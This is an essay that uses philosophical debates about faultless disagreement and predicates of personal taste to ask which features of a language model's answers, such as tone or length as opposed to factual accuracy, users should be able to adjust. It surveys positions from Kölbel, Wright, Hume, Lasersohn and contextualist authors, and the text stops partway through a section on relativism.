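# Faultless disagreement and matters of taste as a test for what users may adjust in a language model

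## What the test says and where it comes from

In a faultless disagreement, one person judges that something is so, another judges that it is not, and neither is mistaken. Philosophers of language have argued about faultless disagreement for some two decades, mostly with examples of food, jokes and paintings. The idea also bears on the question of which features of a large language model's answers users should be able to set for themselves, and which should stay as the developer made them. One possible answer is that users may set exactly those features about which people can disagree faultlessly.

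### Two disputes about one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the boiling point of ethanol. The model replies, in one formal sentence, that it is 87 degrees Celsius at standard atmospheric pressure. Two people read the reply. The first says it is too stiff, and the second says no, it isn't. Then the first says it gives the wrong boiling point, and the second says no, it doesn't.

In both exchanges one reader asserts something and the other denies it, but they would try to settle the two disagreements differently. A chemistry table shows that ethanol boils at about 78 degrees, so the reader who defended 87 should withdraw the claim. No such table exists for whether a sentence is stiff. The readers can reread the sentence, compare it with how a friend or a textbook would have put it, and still disagree. Few onlookers would conclude that one of them must be mistaken.

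The philosopher Max Kölbel draws the same contrast in *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in London in 2003. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that at least one of them is wrong and that they should recount. When they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they make neither assumption. Kölbel thinks it undeniable that people treat the two cases differently, and he thinks the practice is worth preserving, but he also sets out a short proof that seems to rule out faultless disagreement.

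In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005), the linguist Peter Lasersohn called words such as "tasty", "fun" and "funny" predicates of personal taste, a name philosophers still use. Whether such a word applies seems to depend on someone's reactions. Lasersohn came to the subject through students in his introductory courses, who would ask how sentences like "roller coasters are fun" could be true or false when they are "just matters of opinion". He prefers to speak of taste, because people also hold opinions about facts. Someone who tastes a chili may form the opinion that it contains pork, but there is a fact of the matter about whether it does. The dispute over the boiling point is also about a fact, even if neither reader knows any chemistry, whereas "too stiff" behaves much more like "tasty".

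Kölbel cautions that some disputes about taste do involve a mistake. In his example, a man thinks one film actress is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the other looked like, and a fresh look at a photograph would change his mind. A reader who calls an answer stiff after skimming its opening words is in a similar position. The test is therefore whether people *can* disagree faultlessly on a subject, so one reader's carelessness does not make stiffness a question of fact.

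Lasersohn offers no firm criteria for deciding which words are predicates of personal taste, and he deliberately leaves "good" and "beautiful" aside. This is reasonable in a study of meaning, since "fun" and "tasty" are clear enough to work with. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to sort the features of a chatbot's answers by the same distinction, because many of the words people use to praise or criticise those answers ("helpful", "balanced", "inappropriate") are closer to "good" than to "tasty".

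### What a user can change

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human judgements. In the dominant method of adjustment, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare possible answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that this procedure commits everyone to a single average preference that the developer has chosen. The function has no input for the reader, so someone who likes brevity and someone who likes detail get the same length of answer unless they state their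 preference in the prompt.

A steerable model is one whose answers a user can shift. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, defines steerability as the degree to which one can align a model along a particular dimension, such as a person's preferences or a set of norms. Some of the methods it covers apply when the model answers. The user rewords the prompt or includes examples to imitate, or a filter screens the output. Other methods apply earlier, as when a developer builds the preferences of one user or group into a reward model or into the language model itself. *One Model for All* describes a model that its developer trains once and that then follows whatever trade-off a user specifies, such as between helpfulness and conciseness or between safety and creativity. Since the same technique can adjust safety, a developer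 can't decide what to let users adjust just by looking at what the technique can change.

Commercial products already offer a modest version of this. On 19 December 2025, OpenAI announced new controls over ChatGPT's manner. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, or keep the default. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says the controls work alongside the user's selected personality, custom instructions and saved memories, and let people "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". None of the four controls covers matters of fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

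A *response quality* is a respect in which one answer from a model can be better or worse than another, such as length, humour, formality or accuracy. A *setting* is any means by which a user changes a response quality, such as ChatGPT's menu, an instruction typed in ordinary words, or a weight that the system applies when the model generates its answer. The definition deliberately includes typed instructions that no menu offers, such as "never contradict me", because a rule that covered only menus would miss most of what users do to change a model's answers.

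### Two claims in one sentence

Users may adjust a quality of a response if and only if people can disagree about that quality faultlessly. Here "may" means that a developer should allow the adjustment, not just that the model can be steered that way. In the ethanol answer, formality passes the test, so a user may ask for a chattier tone. The accuracy of the boiling point fails, so a user may not change it to 87 degrees just because they prefer that number.

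The phrase "if, and only if" joins two claims that do not stand or fall together:

- **Sufficiency:** if people can disagree faultlessly about a response quality, users may set it.
- **Necessity:** if people cannot disagree faultlessly about a response quality, users may not set it.

Sufficiency would fail if some quality were a matter of taste but users ought not to control it, perhaps because it affects other people. Necessity would fail if users could legitimately change some quality on which one side is plainly mistaken. Neither counterexample would refute the other claim, and a developer could adopt one claim without the other. A developer who adopted only sufficiency would have to let users adjust every matter of taste and could let them adjust more. One who adopted only necessity could let users adjust only matters of taste, and could withhold even those, such as the choice of emoji.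 The later sections therefore test the two claims separately.

### From the meaning of "tasty" to the design of a product

The test applies a debate in the philosophy of language to a design question, and the connection between the two needs explaining. Philosophers use faultless disagreement mainly as evidence about meaning and truth. In an example from Michele Palmira's *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they are not. A theory of what "tasty" means has to explain how they can contradict each other without either being wrong, or why it only looks that way. Many philosophers conclude that truth in such matters is relative to a person or a standard of taste. Others disagree, including Mihnea Capraru, who tries to explain the same disputes without relative truth in *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*. Philosophers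 are also divided on whether to accept the appearance of faultless disagreement at all, and Palmira lists respected authors on both sides. In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, Crispin Wright (2021) counts the idea among the most important "folk" thoughts about taste and comedy, but reports that most theorists have come to reject it as incoherent.

That is awkward for the test, though perhaps less than it sounds. A philosopher who thinks one of the two aubergine-eaters must, strictly speaking, be wrong can still grant that people treat their dispute differently from one over a headcount, and a developer might be content to rely on that difference. The larger difficulty is that a theory of "tasty" doesn't settle who should choose dinner. Neither Kölbel nor Lasersohn proposes the test. The step from "neither of us is mistaken" to "each of us may have it our own way"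 requires a further premise about authority, which needs its own argument. The premise is roughly that where nobody can be mistaken, nobody is entitled to overrule the person who will read the answer.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what role the people who compare answers during training should play. He recommends that developers split these raters' judgements into separate dimensions and treat each according to the standard behind it. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is an objective matter, so the raters' judgements count as evidence about a fact. Whether the model should sound excited or neutral has, for Coyne, no objectively correct answer. His division matches the test up to this point, but he then gives the choice of tone to the designers, arguing that a company has property rights in its model and a reputational interest in how it talks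 to people. Designers may consult raters about what customers like, but they have no moral obligation to. Coyne also sees no objective fact about what is offensive, but he refers that question to the standards of the community.

So when there is no fact of the matter, at least three parties could make the decision: the company, the community and the individual user. Coyne asks how to train the model in the first place, which leaves room for compromise, since a company can choose a default tone and still let each user change it, as ChatGPT's controls do. But if the argument from property rights is as strong as Coyne thinks, the company would do no wrong by offering no such controls, and sufficiency would be false even for tone.

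*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) studies how language models handle questions on which people disagree. It argues that disagreement is not always a good reason for a model to give a neutral or nuanced answer, because the model's creators may want it to take a stand, and creators in different regions may want different stands. The argument covers disagreement in general, including disagreement in which somebody is at fault, and does not address users' settings. It is still a reason not to draw quick conclusions about what a developer must do from the fact that people disagree.

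### Why the test is attractive, and how far

The test gives developers a principle for defending their choice of which settings users may adjust. Without one, the choice reflects only what the company happened to be comfortable with. A developer who lets users adjust warmth but not accuracy can explain this by pointing to a difference between the two. Critics can use the same test to challenge the developer, by showing that people can disagree faultlessly about something it has locked, or that they can't do so about something it lets users adjust.

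The test would also spare the developer from ruling on taste. If neither reader is wrong about the stiffness of the ethanol answer, a company that fixed one level of formality for everybody could not defend it as correct, because it would only have preferred its own taste to theirs. OpenAI is similarly reluctant to rule on morality. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would find itself "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's published rules therefore leave users considerable room, though on grounds other than faultless disagreement.

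This relief is only partial, because somebody still has to decide which disputes are matters of taste. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* calls disagreement over such classifications meta-disagreement. It treats "is a hot dog a sandwich?" as obviously having no agreed answer to discover, but acknowledges that people may disagree over whether "were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" belongs in the same class. Disputes over model answers are also mixed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined by hand the cases in two collections of ratings where raters preferred different answers. Many of these splits concerned how a response should be organised, and for some requests the preference often came down to personal taste. But raters also split over whether a model should have refused a request on safety grounds, and few developers would treat that as a matter of taste, like the choice between paragraphs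 and bullet points, without much more argument.

It is also unclear whether there is a sharp boundary between fact and taste. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), Kelsey Kraus and Margaret Kroll of Cisco place data-labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. At one end are tasks such as counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, where disagreement probably means that somebody has miscounted. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist or political language, for which raters must draw on their own backgrounds and beliefs. In between are tasks that clear guidelines can define but on which reasonable people will still sometimes differ, such as saying what an ambiguous image shows. A scale suits researchers who must decide how to treat conflicting labels, but the test requires a yes or a no for each response quality. A developer who has to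 choose the cut-off point is exercising some of the discretion that the test was supposed to remove.

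## What "neither is wrong" can mean

Whether a response quality passes the test depends on what counts as a mistake. A mistake can be a false belief or bad reasoning, and some questions pass in one sense but fail in the other. The test also depends on answering Kölbel's short proof, because if the proof is sound, no disagreement is faultless.

### A proof that somebody is always wrong

Kölbel divides the definition of faultless disagreement into two conditions on a pair of thinkers, A and B, and a claim, p:

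- (a) A judges that p, and B judges that not-p;
- (b) neither A nor B has made a mistake.

Condition (a) requires the two people to take opposite sides on the same claim. If A says "I'm hungry" and B says "I'm not", they have not disagreed. Kölbel illustrates condition (b) with Olivia, who thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks the reverse. Both know the work well and have thought about it long enough. Kölbel suggests that each may then hold the view she ought to hold, so that either would make a mistake by changing her mind.

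The proof has two premises. The first is the schema "it is true that p if and only if p", and the second is that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. Kölbel takes the second premise to mean only that a claim's being untrue is a reason not to believe it, and other reasons might outweigh it.

Suppose that a model takes 600 words to explain how to descale a kettle. Ana judges that the answer is too long, and Ben judges that it is not. The proof then runs as follows:

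1. Ana judges that the answer is too long.
2. Ben judges that the answer is not too long.
3. Suppose that the answer is too long.
4. Then it is not true that the answer is not too long. (By the schema, that would be true only if the answer were not too long, and line 3 supposes that it is.)
5. So Ben believes something untrue, and has made a mistake.
6. Suppose instead that the answer is not too long.
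7. Then, by the schema again, it is not true that the answer is too long.
8. So Ana believes something untrue, and has made a mistake.
9. In either case, Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

The same nine lines work for any claim whatever. If the proof is sound, no response quality passes the test. Sufficiency would then give users no permissions at all, and necessity would stop them from changing even the number of emoji. Anyone who wants to use the test must therefore find a faulty step or a different sense of "mistake". The main responses treat the proof as follows:

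| Response | What happens to the proof | Verdict on Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated realism | It stands | One of them is wrong |
| Mitigated realism | It stands, but "mistake" has a second sense | One believes something false, though both may have reasoned well |
| Intuitionist realism | Line 9 does not follow, though a weaker conclusion does | They can't both be free of mistake, but nobody has to say that one of them is mistaken |
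| Kölbel's relativism | The principle about belief changes | Neither need be mistaken |
| Wright's later view | It stands, but "false" implies no fault in matters of taste | Each can call the other's view false without finding fault |
| Contextualism | Lines 1 and 2 concern different claims | Neither is mistaken, but they don't disagree |
| Expressivism | The truth schema does not apply to taste | Neither believes anything false |

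Expressivists do not avoid the proof just by refusing to call taste judgements true or false. Kölbel points out that we can state the principle about belief without the word "true": if not-p, then it is a mistake to judge that p. An expressivist who thinks that Ana and Ben really contradict each other will find this version hard to reject, and it is enough to repeat the proof.

### Realists and the true judges

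An unmitigated realist accepts line 9. On this view, either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which. But this doesn't explain why people treat disputes over headcounts so differently from disputes over sardines.

David Hume made a better case for a standard of taste in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on the observer's feelings, but argued that some observers are better placed to feel it. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Hume's true judge of the arts has the same delicacy of taste, along with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of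 taste, and people who disagree with it have probably missed something.

An experienced editor might be a true judge of length. She notices that the kettle answer gives the same warning twice and that its last paragraph repeats its first. Once she points this out, Ben may well agree that the answer was too long. Iacona's *Faultless or Disagreement* describes wine drinkers who treat some of their disputes as ones that experience can settle. Two connoisseurs buy a Barolo and a Barbaresco for €100 each and prefer different bottles. They say so once or twice and then change the subject. Then a friend tastes the Barolo and says it is no better than the boxed wine he brought, which cost €0.99. This time the connoisseurs argue, because they think anyone with enough experience would agree with them.

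Iacona uses the two scenes to defend the proof. The connoisseurs are only reporting what each likes, so neither is wrong, but they don't really disagree. The friend does disagree with them, but he is wrong. The proof rules out only disagreements in which neither side is wrong, and Iacona doubts that anyone has a clear example of one. Ana and Ben could be an example only if they keep contradicting each other after the editor has cut the repetition.

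Hume allowed that good judges may differ because of their temperaments or the customs of their age and country, and he called such differences "blameless on both sides". A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no point in arguing him out of it. Ana wants only the instructions, while Ben likes to know why vinegar dissolves limescale, and no editor can show that either has missed something. Hume's true judges can tell a developer that an answer is repetitive, but not how much explanation every reader should want. They can also be wrong. Hume thought it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and few critics would now agree with him.

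A mitigated realist holds that either Ana or Ben believes something false, though both may have reached their beliefs properly. Kölbel finds this position in Wright's book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), which introduced the idea of cognitive command. Roughly, a subject exerts cognitive command if people can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a cognitive shortcoming, such as overlooked evidence or a slip in reasoning. Headcounts meet this condition, but comedy may not. The realist can therefore distinguish fact from taste, but Kölbel finds it puzzling how Ben could end up with a false belief if he understands the question, has all the relevant information and reasons correctly. If the evidence left the matter open, Ben should have formed no view.

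Wright later tried changing the logic. Line 9 assumes that the answer either is or is not too long, and intuitionistic logic does not accept that assumption for every claim. But a revised proof does not need it. Suppose that neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken. If the answer were too long, Ben would be mistaken, so it is not too long. But then Ana is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition. So it cannot be that neither is mistaken. Classical logic allows the further inference that one of them is mistaken, but intuitionistic logic does not.

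Kölbel thinks this gains very little, since the intuitionist still can't deny that one of them is mistaken. Wright has since given up the proposal for a different reason. He now thinks an account of faultless disagreement must satisfy what he calls parity, which means that the people in the dispute, as well as onlookers, must be able to regard the opposing view as no worse than their own. Ana thinks the answer is too long, which commits her to thinking Ben's view is false, whatever logic she uses.

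### Changing what counts as a mistake

Kölbel keeps the schema and the logic but revises the principle about belief. In his version, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*, where a perspective assigns truth or falsity to each claim. "The answer is too long" may be true in Ana's perspective and false in Ben's. Line 5 then no longer follows, because Ben has made a mistake only if his belief is untrue in his own perspective, and line 8 fails for the same reason. For headcounts, the rules of correct belief do not allow two people's perspectives to differ, so one of them must still be wrong. Kölbel also considers exempting matters of taste from the original principle, but rejects this because nobody could then ever be wrong about whether sardines are tasty.

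People cannot choose their perspectives. Kölbel thinks that the rules for using a word like "tasty" tie a person's perspective to their reactions. Someone disgusted by anchovies does not have a perspective in which anchovies are tasty, whatever she says. Ana could be wrong about length in the same way if she calls every 600-word answer too long but enjoys reading them all and complains when the short ones leave things out. A user can therefore choose a setting that doesn't suit her own taste.

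The revised principle faces an objection that Wright takes from the philosophers Mark Richard and Paul Boghossian. If Ana believes that the answer is too long, she must also believe that Ben's belief is false, and therefore that he is mistaken. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, answers this on Kölbel's behalf. Ben is supposed to believe what is true by his own standard, so Ana should not hold him to hers. But Dugas rejects Kölbel's view on other grounds. Kölbel says that contradictory claims cannot both be true, yet he allows Ana's and Ben's beliefs both to be true, each by its owner's standard. Dugas concludes that the two beliefs do not contradict each other and that the disagreement is only apparent.

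Wright now tries to separate "false" from "mistaken" without making truth relative. He suggests that when Ana calls Ben's view false in a matter of basic taste, she is only saying that she disagrees with it. In other subjects truth is more substantial, and a false belief does involve a fault. On this view the proof is valid, but in matters of basic taste its conclusion doesn't imply that anyone is at fault.

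Wright still needs to explain how a taste judgement can go wrong. He lists four circumstances in which a speaker should retreat from "this is fun" to "well, I'm enjoying it". The speaker's reactions may vary for no clear reason, as when someone loves playing bridge on some evenings and is bored on others. Other people may not share the reaction, like the grey-faced companions of a man enjoying a roller coaster. Moral considerations may override it, as when an audience laughed at the comedian Tommy Cooper sliding down the stage curtain, until they realised he was having a heart attack. Or something like alcohol, or toothpaste in the case of food, may have distorted the reaction. On Wright's account, two people disagree faultlessly only if nothing of this sort undermines either judgement.

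That condition is stricter than a settings menu needs. If everyone else likes the kettle answer, perhaps Ana should weaken her claim from "it's too long" to "it's too long for me". But that gives a developer no reason to refuse her a shorter answer, because the setting only has to fit what she likes.

### False beliefs and bad reasoning

When two diners work out a 12 per cent tip and get different answers, at least one has slipped in the arithmetic or pressed a wrong key. Wright calls this a cognitive-procedural fault. At least one also has the wrong answer, which Wright calls an alethic fault. The two usually go together, but a diner whose two slips cancel out gets the right answer by a bad method, and someone who reasons well from misleading evidence can form a false belief. Wright counts a disagreement as faultless only if it involves neither fault.

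Hu (2018), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, requires only that both sides reason well. On this account, either Olivia or Felicity believes something false about Matisse and Picasso, but their disagreement is faultless if both are "optimally justified". Each must be blameless in holding her belief and must have formed it by a reliable method, and there must be no reason to think anyone will make that method more reliable in future. A reliable method need only produce more true beliefs than false ones, so two people can use such methods and still contradict each other. Hu answers Kölbel's puzzle about the flawless thinker in the same way. Olivia and Felicity are not flawless if the word means infallible, but a thinker who is flawless in the sense of being as good as anyone can now be can still be wrong.

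Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, also argues that Wright gave up too soon on the idea that two well-informed people can disagree without epistemic fault even though only one of them is right. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) argues that people who believe in objective moral truth can accept faultless moral disagreements if they understand "faultless" in this way.

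Critics object that the epistemic account would also count disputes about plain facts as faultless. Hu's strict definition excludes the simplest of these. If one person thinks there are 1,000 people in a room and another thinks there are 998, they can ask everyone to sign a sheet on the way out, so at least one of them has not used the best available method. But Hu accepts that some factual disputes are faultless. Plato says that Socrates proposed a fine of thirty minas instead of the death penalty, while Xenophon says that he refused to propose any penalty. Two equally skilled historians may read the same texts and trust different authors. Hu thinks their disagreement may be as faultless as the one about Matisse and Picasso.

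The test therefore has two versions. In the truth version, users may set a response quality if and only if people can disagree about it without either side believing something false. In the reasoning version, they may set it if and only if people can disagree about it without either side reasoning badly. If Kölbel or Wright is right about taste, the length of the kettle answer passes both. The question of what Socrates proposed passes only the reasoning version, because he either offered to pay the fine or didn't, so one side believes something false. The reasoning version would therefore let a user instruct a model to state as settled fact that he offered to pay it.

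The reasoning version permits still more if good reasoning only has to be blameless. A student whose textbook misprints the boiling point of ethanol as 87 degrees is blameless in believing it, so users could adjust even what the model says about the boiling point. Hu's higher standard avoids this result, but what it permits can change as new evidence appears. If archaeologists found a court record of Socrates' trial, the historians' disagreement would stop being faultless, and a developer who had offered the setting would have to withdraw it.

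The case for the test requires the truth version, because it relies on the premise that where nobody can be mistaken, nobody is entitled to overrule the person who will read the answer. If one side believes something false, however innocently, a developer has a reason to keep the model from repeating it. But the truth version is harder to apply, because people may misjudge whether anyone's belief is false. Hu suspects that people who say neither Olivia nor Felicity believes anything false are confusing this with the thought that it is hard to tell which of them does. Hu offers this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. *The Appearance of Faultless Disagreement* (2011) goes further, arguing that a disagreement can look faultless only to people who are grossly ignorant or irrational, or who already accept a crude relativism.

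Even Hu allows that two people who disagree about whether apples are more delicious than bananas may both be free of false belief, so the epistemic account does not make the truth version useless. But a developer can't directly observe whether a belief is false. It can observe that careful people keep disagreeing, but they do so about Socrates as well as about the length of answers.

### When there is a point in arguing

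The philosopher Huw Price has argued that disagreement gives people a reason to argue only if it signals error. As Kölbel reports it, Price imagines a community that has no rule making it a mistake to assert something untrue, so its members' assertions are "merely opinionated". When two members contradict each other, neither has any reason to think that somebody is wrong, so they have no motive to discuss it. They lose the benefits of exchanging evidence and catching each other's slips. Price thinks that such a community would soon adopt the rule.

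Kölbel agrees with Price that treating disagreement as a sign of error has benefits, but denies that every subject needs this rule. A belief about whether sardines are tasty guides what a person eats, and people's constitutions differ, so Kölbel thinks it would be "crazy" to insist that people agree about it. He thinks the most sensible system of communication applies the rule in some areas and permits faultless disagreement in others. Children learn the difference as they learn the language, since a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will usually still let a child call it delicious. This seems a good answer to Price, whose argument shows only that a community needs the rule for some subjects.

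Disagreement can also give people a reason to doubt themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a sister who remembers the family piano in a different room of the childhood home than you do. In *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, Carter asks whether the relativist's faultless disagreements can ever give people such a reason. Philosophers are divided over how much epistemic peers, people with equally good evidence and equal ability, should change their beliefs when they disagree. Conformists hold that each peer should revise the disputed belief. Adam Elga, a conformist, thinks each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own. Non-conformists hold that a peer may keep the belief unchanged.

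In Carter's example, Libby thinks the comedian Bob Saget is funny, and Eunice, a colleague who usually shares her sense of humour, thinks he isn't. The conformist's advice to revise their beliefs makes sense only if each thought beforehand that the other was equally likely to be right. But if "Bob Saget is funny" is true for Libby and false for Eunice, it is hard to see what they were equally likely to be right about. Carter concludes that a faultless disagreement, as relativists describe it, never requires either side to revise a belief, and doubts that it is disagreement at all.

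Palmira (2014), in *Why Truth-Relativists Should Be Non-Conformists*, replies to Carter that relativists should side with the philosophers who stand firm when others disagree. Wright, who is not a relativist, similarly requires that an account of faultless disagreement not force either person to lose confidence merely on learning that the other disagrees, which Carter counts as a defect. Carter and Wright disagree about whether disagreement must be able to give people a reason for doubt, or does so only when there is a fact to be wrong about. Carter's example may also understate what Libby can learn. Eunice usually laughs at the same things, so her reaction could make Libby wonder whether she herself had merely been in a silly mood. That would give Libby a reason to check her own response, but a weaker one than a reason to give Eunice's verdict equal weight.

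Dugas concludes that once two people know they are judging by different standards of taste, they should not keep trying to persuade each other, because success would mean getting the other person to believe something false by that person's own standard. Each can argue only that the other has misapplied that standard.

The same reasoning suggests when a model should argue with a user. If Ana complains that the kettle answer is too long, the model should write less next time instead of defending the length. Her complaint is good evidence of what she wants, though it doesn't show that the answer was too long for everyone. But if she wants to drop the warning against mixing descaler with bleach because she thinks the two are harmless together, she is wrong about a fact, and the model should tell her so. If she has asked for every step, the model can also appeal to her own standard by pointing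 out that a shorter answer will leave some steps out.

Price's reasons for arguing apply in full when a user insists that ethanol boils at 87 degrees. One side is wrong, and the model should give its evidence and consider any that the user offers. The model can't expect to settle the question of Socrates' penalty, but it should still tell a user who has read only Plato what Xenophon wrote.

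## Whose standard makes a taste judgement true

Suppose the model ends its instructions for descaling a kettle with a pun about letting off steam. Ana says "This is funny", and Ben says "No, it isn't". If neither is wrong, their different senses of humour presumably help explain why, but philosophers disagree about how.

Smith's *Relativism, Disagreement and Predicates of Personal Taste* introduces the options with an example from John Locke. If somebody carries a chessboard into another room, chessmen that stay on their squares have moved relative to the house but not relative to the board. Someone who says "the chessmen haven't moved" may mean that they haven't moved relative to the board. Or the speaker may mean only that they haven't moved, and that claim may be true relative to the board and false relative to the house.

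Contextualists think that when Ana calls the pun funny, a standard of humour is part of what she asserts. Relativists think that she asserts only that the pun is funny, and that this is true relative to some standards and false relative to others. Expressivists think that she is mainly showing her amusement. All three groups have to explain why people stop arguing about the chessmen once they find out that they have been using different frames of reference, while Ana and Ben may keep arguing about the pun even if they know all about each other's sense of humour.

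### Contextualism and the missing disagreement

For a contextualist, the situation in which Ana speaks supplies a standard, usually her own:

- "This is funny", said by Ana, is true if and only if the pun is funny by Ana's standard.
- "This isn't funny", said by Ben, is true if and only if the pun is not funny by Ben's standard.

The word "funny" works a little like "I", which refers to whoever uses it. Both sentences can therefore be true, so Kölbel's proof does not apply.

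Probably the best argument for this view is that the same dish gives different people different experiences, and there seems to be no good reason to count one person's experience as correct and everybody else's as an illusion. *Disagreement about Taste* (Marques and García-Carpintero, 2014) adapts this argument from Jonathan Cohen's work on colour and concludes that tastiness is a relation between a food and a standard of taste. The view also fits some conversations well. *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates* (Dinges and Zakkou, 2020) quotes a dialogue by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a man who wants to buy a friend a gift asks for her favourite treat. She answers that licorice is tasty. He says it isn't, and she replies that she was just saying that she likes it.

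The standard need not be the speaker's. Someone watching a cat eat can say that the cat food must be tasty without wanting any. Schaffer allows "tasty" to mean tasty either to the speaker or to the typical person. Marques and García-Carpintero think that "is tasty" normally means more than "tastes good to me now" and concerns how a food tastes to a number of relevantly similar people in suitable conditions. On their view, Ana could be wrong about the pun if she laughed only because she was overtired.

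The usual objection to contextualism is that it fails to explain why people seem to disagree about taste. Two experienced diners might differ over whether Noma, in Copenhagen, is a better restaurant than Mugaritz, in the Basque Country. If one says that Noma is better by her standard and the other says that it is not better by his, each can accept what the other has said without changing their own mind. But when they simply say "Noma is better" and "No, it isn't", they seem to disagree.

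Berškytė and Stevens (2022), in *Faultless disagreement without contradiction*, raise a different difficulty for contextualists. If "the Big Dipper is fun" already means that the rollercoaster is fun for the speaker, adding "well, it's fun for me" should be pointless. Yet people say this when someone contradicts them, and they don't seem to be repeating themselves. A contextualist might reply that the speaker is clarifying whose standard she had in mind. Berškytė and Stevens therefore consider a speaker who begins, "The Big Dipper is fun, but I know most people don't like it", which leaves little doubt that she is speaking for herself. "Well, it's fun for me" still seems to add something. The example counts against contextualism, though perhaps not decisively, since people also repeat themselves to retreat or to end an argument.

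### Bringing the disagreement back

Dan López de Sa, a contextualist, answers the main objection by appealing to presuppositions, which are things a speaker treats as common ground. Someone who says "It was John who infected the computer" presupposes that somebody infected it. Similarly, López de Sa thinks, someone who says "this is funny" presupposes that the people talking share a sense of humour. If Ana and Ben did share one, one of them would be right about the pun and the other wrong, which is why they sound as if they disagree. But they don't share one, so their presupposition is false.

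The philosopher Carl Baker objects that this supposed presupposition doesn't behave like others. Someone who hears that it was John who infected the computer can protest, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that somebody had infected it". But it would be odd for Ben to protest, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we shared a sense of humour". In reply, Marques and García-Carpintero suggest that ordinary speakers treat tastiness as something a food simply has, much as people who know no physics treat two events as simply simultaneous. Such speakers would not notice that they were taking a shared standard for granted.

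Their bigger objection to the proposal is that the disagreement should disappear once the speakers discover the false assumption. Suppose one person says "he is Scottish" about a man across the room, and another says "no, he isn't" because she is thinking of the man they were discussing earlier. Once each learns whom the other meant, they stop disagreeing. The same happens when one person calls a basketball player "short" and another says "not short" because they draw the line at slightly different heights. But the two diners can know that their standards differ and still seem to disagree about Noma.

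Ana and Ben may be negotiating how to use the word "funny". The linguist Chris Barker pointed out that when everybody knows a man's height, a speaker who calls him short is telling them where she draws the line, or where she would like others to draw it, rather than anything new about his height. Tim Sundell has used this idea to defend contextualism about taste. On his approach, Ana and Ben might each know exactly what makes the other laugh and still argue over what to call funny. This explains why learning more about each other doesn't end the argument, but not why they should care whether they use the word in the same way.

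Marques and García-Carpintero think people care about disagreements of taste because their attitudes conflict. Two people's desires conflict when they can't both get what they want. As David Lewis noted, having different desires is not enough. Someone who wants the last piece of cake is not in conflict with someone who is full, but two people who both want it are in conflict even though they have the same desire. If one diner wants to eat at Noma and the other at Mugaritz, they can book separate tables. But if one wants *them both* to prefer Noma and the other wants them both to prefer Mugaritz, at least one will be disappointed.

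Marques and García-Carpintero use a simple game to explain part of why people would want this. Two players each choose A or B without consulting the other. If both choose A, they get €100, and if both choose B, €10. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Almost anyone would choose A, but the standard theory of rational choice can't explain why, because B is also the best reply to a partner who chooses B. The choice is easy once the players ask "what should *we* do?" Marques and García-Carpintero suggest that people have desires, as well as plans, about "us", and that evolution favoured such desires because groups with shared preferences find it easier to act together. They admit that this is only a sketch, and that it may be unclear who "we" are in a given dispute.

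The explanation seems right for restaurant critics compiling a joint ranking. It is less convincing for two strangers, Ana and Ben, who read a chatbot's answers on separate phones, since Ana has no obvious reason to want Ben to enjoy the puns she likes. Separate settings give both of them what they want unless she does want that, and even then her wish is hardly a reason to make Ben read puns.

A contextualist can describe a humour setting as filling in a missing standard. "Make it funnier" is incomplete until something settles whose sense of humour counts, just as "remind me at nine" is incomplete without a time zone. Ana's setting supplies her own. Whether a pun is funny by that standard is a question of fact, and both she and the model can get it wrong. On the bargaining view, a setting records an agreement about a word. If Ana tells the model that by "funny" she means dry understatement,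 the model can adopt her usage at once because it has no reason to insist on another. Ana and Ben would need to bargain over the word only if they shared an account.

### Relative truth

Relativists keep a single claim for Ana to assert and Ben to deny. In Lasersohn's version, the claim that the pun is funny is true or false only relative to a judge as well as a possible world. We can write it as a function F from judges and worlds to truth values:

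F(j, w) = true if and only if, in world w, the pun is funny to judge j.

So F(Ana, w) is true and F(Ben, w) is false, while the claim that the pun is *not* funny has the opposite values. The claim that the pun contains a verb has the same value for every judge. As with Kölbel's perspectives, Ben can reject exactly what Ana said without either of them being mistaken.

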